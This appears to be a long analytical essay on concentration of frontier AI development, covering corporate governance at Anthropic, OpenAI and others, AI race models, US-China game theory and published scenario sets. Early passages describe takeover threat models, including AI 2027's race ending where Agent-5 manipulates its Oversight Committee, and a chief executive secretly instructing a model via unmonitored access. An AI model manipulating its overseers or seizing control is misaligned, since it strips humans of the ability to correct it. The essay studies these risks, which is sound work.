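A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that the AI's main tool, subtle political manipulation, would be strong enough. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that an AI less skilled at politics than the scenario's Agent-5 could raise the odds of success at most tenfold. If a chief executive had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming dictator without such help, the chance with it would be at most about one in 100. A takeover like the scenario's would still be unlikely, but one in 100 is a high risk for something so hard to reverse. The objection depends on how hard it is to shift politics by, for example, adjusting what people see on social media, which the commenter admitted knowing little about.

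In AI 2027's race ending, nobody at the company can direct the AI any longer. The company's formal structure is unchanged and the Oversight Committee still meets, but Agent-5 manipulates it. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a future in which the values of "one to 10 minds", all of them AIs, direct an enormous amount of AI activity. He objects that nobody gets to choose those values while alignment remains unsolved.

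| Scenario | Who formally decides | Whom the strongest AI obeys | Smallest group in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The Oversight Committee | The Oversight Committee | Enough members to win a vote |
| Kastner's scenario | Existing company and state bodies | The chief executive | One person |
| AI 2027, race ending | The Oversight Committee | No human | One AI system |

AI 2027's two endings have the same type of formal arrangement, but humanity survives in only one. Access and logs distinguish the cases better. According to an abstract of Kastner's scenario, preventing its outcome requires oversight by several parties, publication of the rules that a model follows, and an end to unmonitored administrative access. Ending unmonitored access would make a secret instruction much harder to give, but it would do little about an AI that had formed its own goals.

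### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the company's stock market listing, describes how control is divided between its seven co-founders and a trust. The co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to be an independent body that holds the company to its public purpose, and its trustees own no equity in Anthropic, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of a new trustee.

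The co-founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder held about 240 million ordinary shares in October. Another block of 846.8 million shares made up about 5 percent of the company, which implies that the seven co-founders together owned about 10 percent. A majority of them must agree to cast the Class F votes as a block, so four people who together own less than 6 percent of the company can decide a general shareholder vote. If they cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

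The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two would be a majority, so the smallest group that can decide a shareholder vote could fall from four to two without any change in the rules.

Anthropic's shareholders do not run its AI models, and the trust can choose most of the directors who oversee the chief executive. The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three people could install four of the seven directors, and those four could replace the chief executive. It is unclear whether a simple majority is enough, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. Before the listing, loops (2026) complained about this in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

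The trust is weaker than its board majority suggests. According to loops, one of its four board seats was empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have voted to save his own job, but the trust's directors could have lost on most other questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote on certain limited matters. Few companies give staff a formal say, but here it serves only as a counterweight to the trust.

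The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which gives it an exemption. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She and the chief executive are siblings, so counting them as two independent people may be a mistake when estimating the size of the smallest group.

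It is less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Both can be true if the trust can veto a few major steps, such as handing a very capable model to someone else, but has no role in other decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management leave release decisions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October.

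### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Two of Anthropic's competitors have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk controls a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each can therefore choose his company's board alone. Directors could still vote against him, but he could replace them afterwards.

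As Lichtenberg points out, Anthropic's Class F share follows the same principle, but it takes several founders to use it, and it does not elect most of the directors. On paper, Anthropic's chief executive is easier to dismiss than Meta's or SpaceX's. That comparison concerns legal authority and does not cover how many engineers at any of these companies could use the strongest model without supervision, or who would notice.

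### OpenAI and the lesson of 2023

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial company. The Foundation holds only 26 percent of the shares, but under an agreement with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director, Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

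Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. A committee can stop the release if it learns of a problem in time. This power may not prevent the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since insiders could misuse a model that the company never released.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Aprill suspects they will find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. But the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

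The Foundation's strongest power is to replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board already had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, and on 17 November it fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered to hire them. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

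An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Staff might be less loyal to a chief executive who was plainly putting people at risk. A board with a strong case could also explain it in public, which OpenAI's directors hardly did.

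The board's legal authority was never in much doubt, but it was not enough. The directors also needed employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying chips, and both preferred Altman. Davidson and colleagues treat the staff's ability to refuse as a check on the person at the top, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff used it against the directors who were trying to check Altman.

If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research, the employees' threat to resign would have been much weaker. A board that controlled the models and the chips could then have kept Altman out. But if Altman had controlled them, he could have defied the board without the employees' support.

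## Whether fewer developers or a larger lead makes the outcome safer

People who mainly fear an accident with advanced AI tend to want few developers and a leader with time to spare. People who mainly fear abuse of power tend to want many developers, with none far ahead. The argument from accidents has four premises:

1. Making AI safe takes time and compute that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead.
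2. Developers with close rivals are less willing to give these up.
3. A developer with a large lead, or with no rivals, would spend the time on safety.
4. That would be enough time.

The argument from abuse of power rests on different ones:

1. Whoever controls the only highly capable AI could use it against everyone else.
2. Rival developers make this harder, because they have comparable AI and the expertise to notice wrongdoing.
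3. A flaw in a sole developer's model, or a theft of it, affects everyone who relies on that model.
4. Laws and internal rules cannot fully replace rivals as a check.

All eight premises could be true, in which case concentration would make accidents less likely and tyranny more likely, and the better choice would depend on which risk is larger. The number of developers and the size of the lead can also vary independently. For example, going from ten developers to two does little to slow a race if the remaining two are equally advanced.

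### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument from accidents into mathematical form. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

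A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

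s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The model's other formulas give the risks for teams that know more, again with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
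|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. In the table, adding teams makes the race more dangerous except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams gamble under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

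The size of the lead matters most directly when everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second:

Leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent risk. These figures don't settle whether a larger lead is safer, because the model is built on the disputed assumption that a leader will use its lead for safety. Teams in the model gain nothing from finishing early, winning customers or getting even further ahead, so they have no other use for a lead, while a real developer has plenty.

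The model also leaves out copying between teams, and it has a single finish line. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a government regulator, and another comment pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety to make AI useful. Both changes would probably lower the risk. More seriously, the model counts an AI that works as its owner intends as a success, even if the owner uses it to seize power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which makes sense for the risk they model but ignores the risk that an owner seizes power.

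### What makes states race or hold back

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) keeps the number of players at two, the United States and China, and changes the stakes. The first version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do.

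Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which come with AGI breakthroughs), repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition fiercer. This is surprising for repeated rounds, since players who will meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. That threat may mean little to a player who expects a breakthrough to protect it from retaliation. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or misalignment.

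In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption most favourable to racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous, for three reasons. A rival that expects to be at another state's mercy has good reason to attack first. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other states to copy, and such rapid growth would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people in charge of the project would also have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

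They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs, shown below for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Their table, read in the usual way, has the 0 and the 2 swapped, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races. That contradicts their text, so the swap is presumably a mistake.

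If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. But if racing against a rival that held back were worth 9.9 instead of 2, the state would need to be about 91 percent confident. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be stable in that case, but states would need far more trust in each other to reach it.

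This is why they emphasize verification so strongly. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk that China builds it if the United States does not. The two outcomes are equally bad. A government that cares most about national survival would build it, but an agreement that cut China's chance of building it to below 10 percent would reverse that decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

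The most disputed claim in *The Manhattan Trap* is that a large lead could provoke a pre-emptive attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay criticising deterrence by sabotage, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. If so, a large lead is less provocative than Katzke and Futerman fear. War could still start without a pre-emptive attack, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

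### Anthropic's case for a larger American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheaper systems abroad.

Anthropic argues that China has the talent to keep up but not the compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic wants the American government to close off all three and to promote exports of American AI.

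The paper gives several reasons for wanting the lead, including military security and limits on automated repression. On safety, it argues that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to want careless developers to stay behind, but they aren't evidence that a larger lead would make American developers more careful.

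A lead over China would also not change the race between American companies. Anthropic's preferred scenario still has a few developers at the frontier, all American. Anthropic led OpenAI by only three weeks in September 2026, so if it had paused for six months, OpenAI would have overtaken it no matter how far behind China was. The American government could use the national lead by slowing all American companies at once, so the argument that a larger lead is safer depends on the government being willing to do that.

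Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chinese models compete with its own on price, and distillation helps Chinese developers imitate its models. Other American companies have made similar appeals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea behind these appeals, that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent support for the forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead. Two months after the paper came out, Kimi K3 was only 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

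*The Manhattan Trap* appeared before Anthropic's paper but criticises an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Katzke and Futerman think that if China can steal the results of such a project, the lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack. Anthropic's proposals would make stealing harder, so they would increase the danger of an attack. The objection has less force against a lead that falls short of military dominance, and *2028* describes a continuing contest with no finish line. However, its preferred scenario also relies on an "overwhelming AI advantage" to deter aggression, which China might well regard as a threat.

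Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety and expects them to go best when America is far ahead. Someone who helped write the 2040 proposal discussed below has pointed out that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. A two-year lead might therefore make China keen to negotiate and America reluctant.

### One Western project or several

Merging the Western developers would end the race between them, which a lead over China cannot do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

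A merger would help less with racing than it seems to, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results.

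Merging American developers into one project could either help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling compute might increase the American lead and allow a pause in development later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing a project created solely to beat China could also be politically hard.

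Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might even have more buildings and staff to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought's main worry about a single Western project is that it would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty in the project's models, and the project would have little commercial reason to share its best AI with anyone. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can give one project much more attention than each of five. A well-designed project could let companies adapt and sell its models and be barred from activities such as lobbying. But the people in charge could later abandon these rules, whereas a company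 with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

This conclusion depends on Forethought's view of the risks. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and says that a higher estimate could change its conclusion. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent, for example, might accept a good deal of concentrated power to reduce that risk modestly. Evidence that the government can secure one project but not several could also change the conclusion.

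Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is run. A single project could be restricted to basic training and safety tests, and required to share models slightly behind its best with private companies. Several projects could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These designs would be quite similar in practice, so counting developers would exaggerate the difference between them. A separate Forethought note tentatively supports a single international project, which several governments would control.

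### More developers and a slower frontier

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for adding a frontier developer run by countries other than the United States and China, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The members would depend less on the two leading powers and have more say over how the world governs AI, and the project would also act as a check on the existing developers. In the race model, however, one more team usually means more risk, and a newcomer far behind the leaders might be tempted to skimp on safety.

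The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to avoid this problem by increasing the number of developers while removing the reward for being first. Its main proposal, Plan A, is a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would track down nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause development with AIs at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

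Companies would also have to publish their research, so followers would catch up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo called a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" and said that other companies and countries should be able to reach the frontier. Plan A would therefore mean more developers, smaller leads and much more state direction. An extra developer would add little pressure to cut corners, because nobody could win by rushing past the ceiling.

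Plan A fails if someone can cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A co-author, replying to readers of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the deal falls apart or weakens by then at about 50 percent. If the deal fell apart, the race would resume with much more compute than before, so the plan would have the countries destroy data centres built since the deal. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

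*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it details how the United States and China could punish each other but includes almost nothing on how they would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, the two countries' leaders resolve a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other over the phone. The critique also argues that China, which leads in many other technologies, is unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections over a lead of some months. A commenter added that the governments carrying out any plan to spread power could keep that power for themselves by dropping the parts that protect everyone else.

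One of the authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present race, and that Plan A would put frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries. That is true, but all of those companies would need permission from two governments to go further. Plan A would protect people well against a single company abusing its power, but much less well against the two governments acting together.

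### What leaders have done with their leads

The 2040 proposal also describes a Plan C, which Timewell summarises as using up some of the lead to work on safety. According to the argument from accidents, a leader would do this, but the record so far offers limited support for that claim.

OpenAI's history fits the argument fairly well. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had a clear lead, and spent about six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, with several rivals close behind, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days instead of months. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But this is one company, and by 2025 it was also releasing models far more often, many of which differed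 less from their predecessors than GPT-4 had.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model was then much better than generally available ones at turning software flaws into attacks. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This is the best recent example of a leader using its position to let others prepare. By June, however, Anthropic had a more capable model, Fable 5, on the market. The argument from accidents depends on the leader slowing its research, but Anthropic delayed a release while its research, by METR's estimate, sped up.

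The American government imposed the restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, so they are not examples of a leading developer choosing to give up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic also withheld several stronger models from the public that autumn, but outsiders cannot tell how much it did so out of caution and how much to keep a research advantage.

These leads were all short, so they are weak evidence of what a company two years ahead would do. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will take more than three months and probably more than a year, and he is not sure human researchers could do it in ten years. If he is right, three weeks would make almost no difference even if Anthropic spent all of it on safety, and the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for might still be too short.

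## How published scenario sets turn concentration into an axis

Officials testing a policy against a future with fewer frontier developers, or a larger American lead, will probably start from a published set of scenarios. GO-Science, RAND and CFG each have a set with an axis for concentration, but the three axes measure different things. For example, in one possible world, one American and one Chinese developer are level with each other, far ahead of everyone else, and sell only expensive closed models. GO-Science's definitions put this world at the concentrated end of the axis, while RAND's and CFG's put it among the decentralised ones.

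### GO-Science: developers, openness and price on one scale

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick exercise for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The scenarios use five uncertainties: capability, safety, level and distribution of use, geopolitics, and "ownership, access, and constraints". Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations, and the Office chose five of them.

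The ownership axis covers who controls AI systems, how accessible they are, what infrastructure they run on and what limits their availability. Two of the five scenarios score 5 on its 1-to-5 scale, and the other three score 1. Every other axis has some scores between 1 and 5.

The two scenarios that score 5 for access have little in common. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different actors own and run moderately capable systems. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" is about the release of highly capable open-source models, which could all come from one developer. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scores 1 for access but 5 for use, since its systems are spreading rapidly through the economy and daily life. People can evidently use these systems, so the low access score must reflect who controls them.

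For the June 2026 set, GO-Science moved constraints to the capability axis and renamed the rest "distribution and model access". The new scale combines the numbers of companies and countries at the frontier, the gap between open and closed models, and price. A score of 1 covers any world with only "a few" companies and countries at the frontier, so a sole developer and a small group would get the same score.

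| Scenario | Distribution | Capability | Who builds the leading systems | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Frontier | 5 | 1 | Many companies in several countries | Nearly everyone; open models are almost as good as closed ones |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 1 | American developers, with a narrow lead | Most people; price competition keeps AI affordable |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several American companies | A shortage of compute limits access to the best systems |
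| Take-Off | 2 | 5 | One American public-private partnership | The public gets systems about six months behind the best |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 3 | Two American companies | Most users rely on the leading systems; open models are about 18 months behind |

Take-Off has one American developer and scores 2, while Transformation Economy has two and scores 1. The most likely explanation is that China is close behind in Take-Off, while some American and Chinese competitors have already collapsed in Transformation Economy. If this is the reason, the score also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Openness does not explain the difference, because the main developers in Take-Off have stopped releasing open-weight models and the American government gets new systems months before the public. Price does not explain it either, since AI is affordable for most purposes in both scenarios.

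The scale works especially poorly for a world in which many developers all sell expensive, closed models. Suppose the score is the average of four marks from 1 to 5, for companies, countries, openness and price. Many such developers spread across many countries would get 5, 5, 1 and 1, an average of 3. One American and one Chinese developer that gave their models away would get 1, 1, 5 and 5, which also averages 3. If the many developers were all American, they would get 5, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 2. That is the same score as Take-Off, where a single partnership controls the best AI.

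Whatever the weights, a weighted average lets cheap access make up for a lack of developers. The resulting score may suit an official who wants to know what British firms will pay for AI, but it would mislead one who wants to know how many developers might cut safety work to win a race.

The 2026 scenarios also tie concentration to capability. AI progress slows in Open Frontier, the only scenario with many frontier developers, while the most capable AI appears in Take-Off, where one partnership controls it. Comparing the two therefore reveals little about the effects of concentration, because Take-Off's dangers could come from the AI's greater ability. The 2023 set included a scenario that scored 5 for both capability and access, but the 2026 set has no equivalent. Officials who use the new set will not encounter a world in which many organisations can build AI that outperforms experts at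 nearly everything, even though the argument about misuse by outsiders is strongest in such a world.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the range further when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping the one scenario with many frontier developers. It also redefined access as the infrastructure and capability to deploy AI at scale, and the dependencies this creates. This definition makes sense for a health service, which uses AI but does not build frontier models. However, the department's axis no longer reflects the number of developers.

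### RAND: one leader or a tight race

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* has one axis for how centralised AGI development is and another for who gains power from it. Researchers at RAND drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised the drafts. They chose futures with large effects over the most probable ones. Interviewees regularly named centralisation as important, and the researchers also found it useful because American policy can influence it, for example through export controls on chips.

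| Who develops AGI | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple actors in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The row labels combine the number of developers with the leader's margin. A leader with several distant followers belongs in the bottom row even though it is not the only developer. In "The New '90s", for instance, other actors trail the United States, according to a summary on Geopolitic.ro (2025). A set of three developers in which one is eight months ahead would not fit either row well, because there is a clear leader but the other two are still competing.

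The rows do not preserve Waltz's distinction between two great powers and many. "Cold War 2", a contest between two powers, as its name suggests, shares a row with "The Wild Frontier", where the United States and its adversaries all lose power. Dozens of developers, some of them outside any government's control, would find it much harder to negotiate than two governments would. RAND also warns that decentralised development could destabilise the world if it makes nonstate actors much stronger.

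RAND considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two columns because such gains often favour one side. That is reasonable for a report about American interests. But for a country such as Brazil or Britain, it might matter more that both superpowers had gained power over it than which of them had gained slightly more.

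RAND acknowledges that its axes are "not fully independent". Governments' decisions before and during AGI development affect how centralised it becomes. Cheaper training would let more actors build AGI and would also make it harder for the United States to dominate. Some dependence is unavoidable because RAND is asking how centralisation affects the balance of power, but the table cannot show how large that effect is. RAND designed the scenarios to demonstrate that centralisation is crucial to the outcome, yet it filled every cell, so each outcome appears once in each row. The table alone is equally consistent with centralisation making no difference. The support for RAND's view comes from the interviews and from the reasoning inside each scenario.

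That reasoning also shows that a scenario can stop matching its row in the table as events unfold. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" starts as a tight race, with companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all developing AGI. The United States and its allies then restrict access to chips and data, and their lead over their rivals grows. The table lists the scenario only as decentralised.

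### CFG: from one dominant actor to several competitors

CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, choosing those that mattered for policy and depended on one another as little as possible. The four exclusions that CFG spells out would leave 210 of the 512 possible combinations. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten clusters, revised them with outside experts, and ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judgements about which futures would be useful to policymakers rather than from removing contradictions.

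CFG's scenarios leave out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the excluded futures unlikely. A reader who treats the scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures could therefore conclude that spreading AI widely is more dangerous than CFG believes.

None of the nine factors measures the number of developers. Two concern the leader's margin, as defined by CFG's one-year thresholds, and one concerns open-weight models. Another is whether the United States and China have both launched big national efforts to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Either an investment of more than $10 billion or the nationalisation of domestic companies counts as such an effort, so a government that only pays for chips can be classified the same way as one that decides what to train.

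The Centre for Future Generations uses centralisation as an axis only when presenting the finished scenarios. *The future of AI* arranges them by the speed of AI progress and by whether development is controlled by "a single dominant actor" or spread across several competing ones. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI* that these axes are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

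The "Big AI" scenario is hard to place on CFG's centralisation axis. Early in the story, three companies are roughly level, with two more close behind. By mid-2027, three American companies hold roughly 85 percent of the global market for advanced AI. CFG's definition counts several competing actors as decentralised. One of the nine factors is whether there is a clear front-runner, and none of these companies appears to be one. But CFG also describes Big AI as a world where a few dominant firms consolidate control, which most people would call centralised. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) summarises the centralised end of the axis as "a few actors", and on that reading Big AI belongs there.

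Big AI does not look extreme when measured by market share. If the three companies have equal shares and many small firms divide the remaining 15 percent, the Herfindahl index is about 0.24 and the effective number of developers is just over four, compared with 4.8 in the real market in early 2026. The three companies are powerful in the story mainly because newcomers cannot afford to enter and customers have no good alternative.

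Big AI has two endings, and three companies dominate in both. In "The Agent Economy", AI agents raise profits and unemployment, and the companies face growing political pressure. In "Silicon Blackmail", the companies respond together to a European plan for stricter data rules, warning that they might reduce their services or leave the market. The European Union backs down, and the companies then use similar threats against American states. They use their position to overrule governments only in this second ending. A scenario about corporate power therefore needs to specify whether the leading companies act together, as well as how many there are, because three companies that act together are close to a single actor.

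### Sets with more steps or more dimensions

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 participants from government, research and industry. The workshop used a more informative scale with three steps. "Multiple actors" could mean ten or more companies with similar capabilities, "bipolar" could mean one leading company or government project in each of the United States and China, and "singleton" means one actor with an unassailable lead.

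The scale still combines the number of developers with the size of the lead, so it has no step for ten developers with a leader one year ahead. But it separates two powers from many, and it leaves out availability on the assumption that AI behind the frontier will be widely accessible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also treat the choice between private companies and state enterprises as a related but separate uncertainty.

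The scenarios themselves lose part of this advantage because they merge steps of the scale, which keeps the number of stories small. One scenario, "Hypercompetition", has "two or more" superintelligent systems that people can control, and another has a single one, so a stand-off between two governments again falls in the same category as a contest among ten companies.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went to the other extreme and used 14 dimensions. Actors, region and race dynamics are three separate dimensions, so the model can keep the same actors and change how fiercely they compete. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which together give 15,116,544 combinations. (The study reports 47 conditions, but its multiplication uses only 46. With one more, the total would be about 20 million.)

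Nobody could write or read that many stories, and even comparing the conditions in pairs takes about 1,000 comparisons. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, then averaged the ratings for each pair. Averaging can hide contradictions. If experts rated both a sole developer and a close race as fairly likely, the pair would also look fairly likely, even though a close race requires at least two developers, so the study needs a separate consistency check to remove such pairs. More dimensions preserve distinctions that a single axis loses, but they create a lot of work, and somebody still has to choose a few combinations for officials to discuss.

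### What a single axis gains and loses

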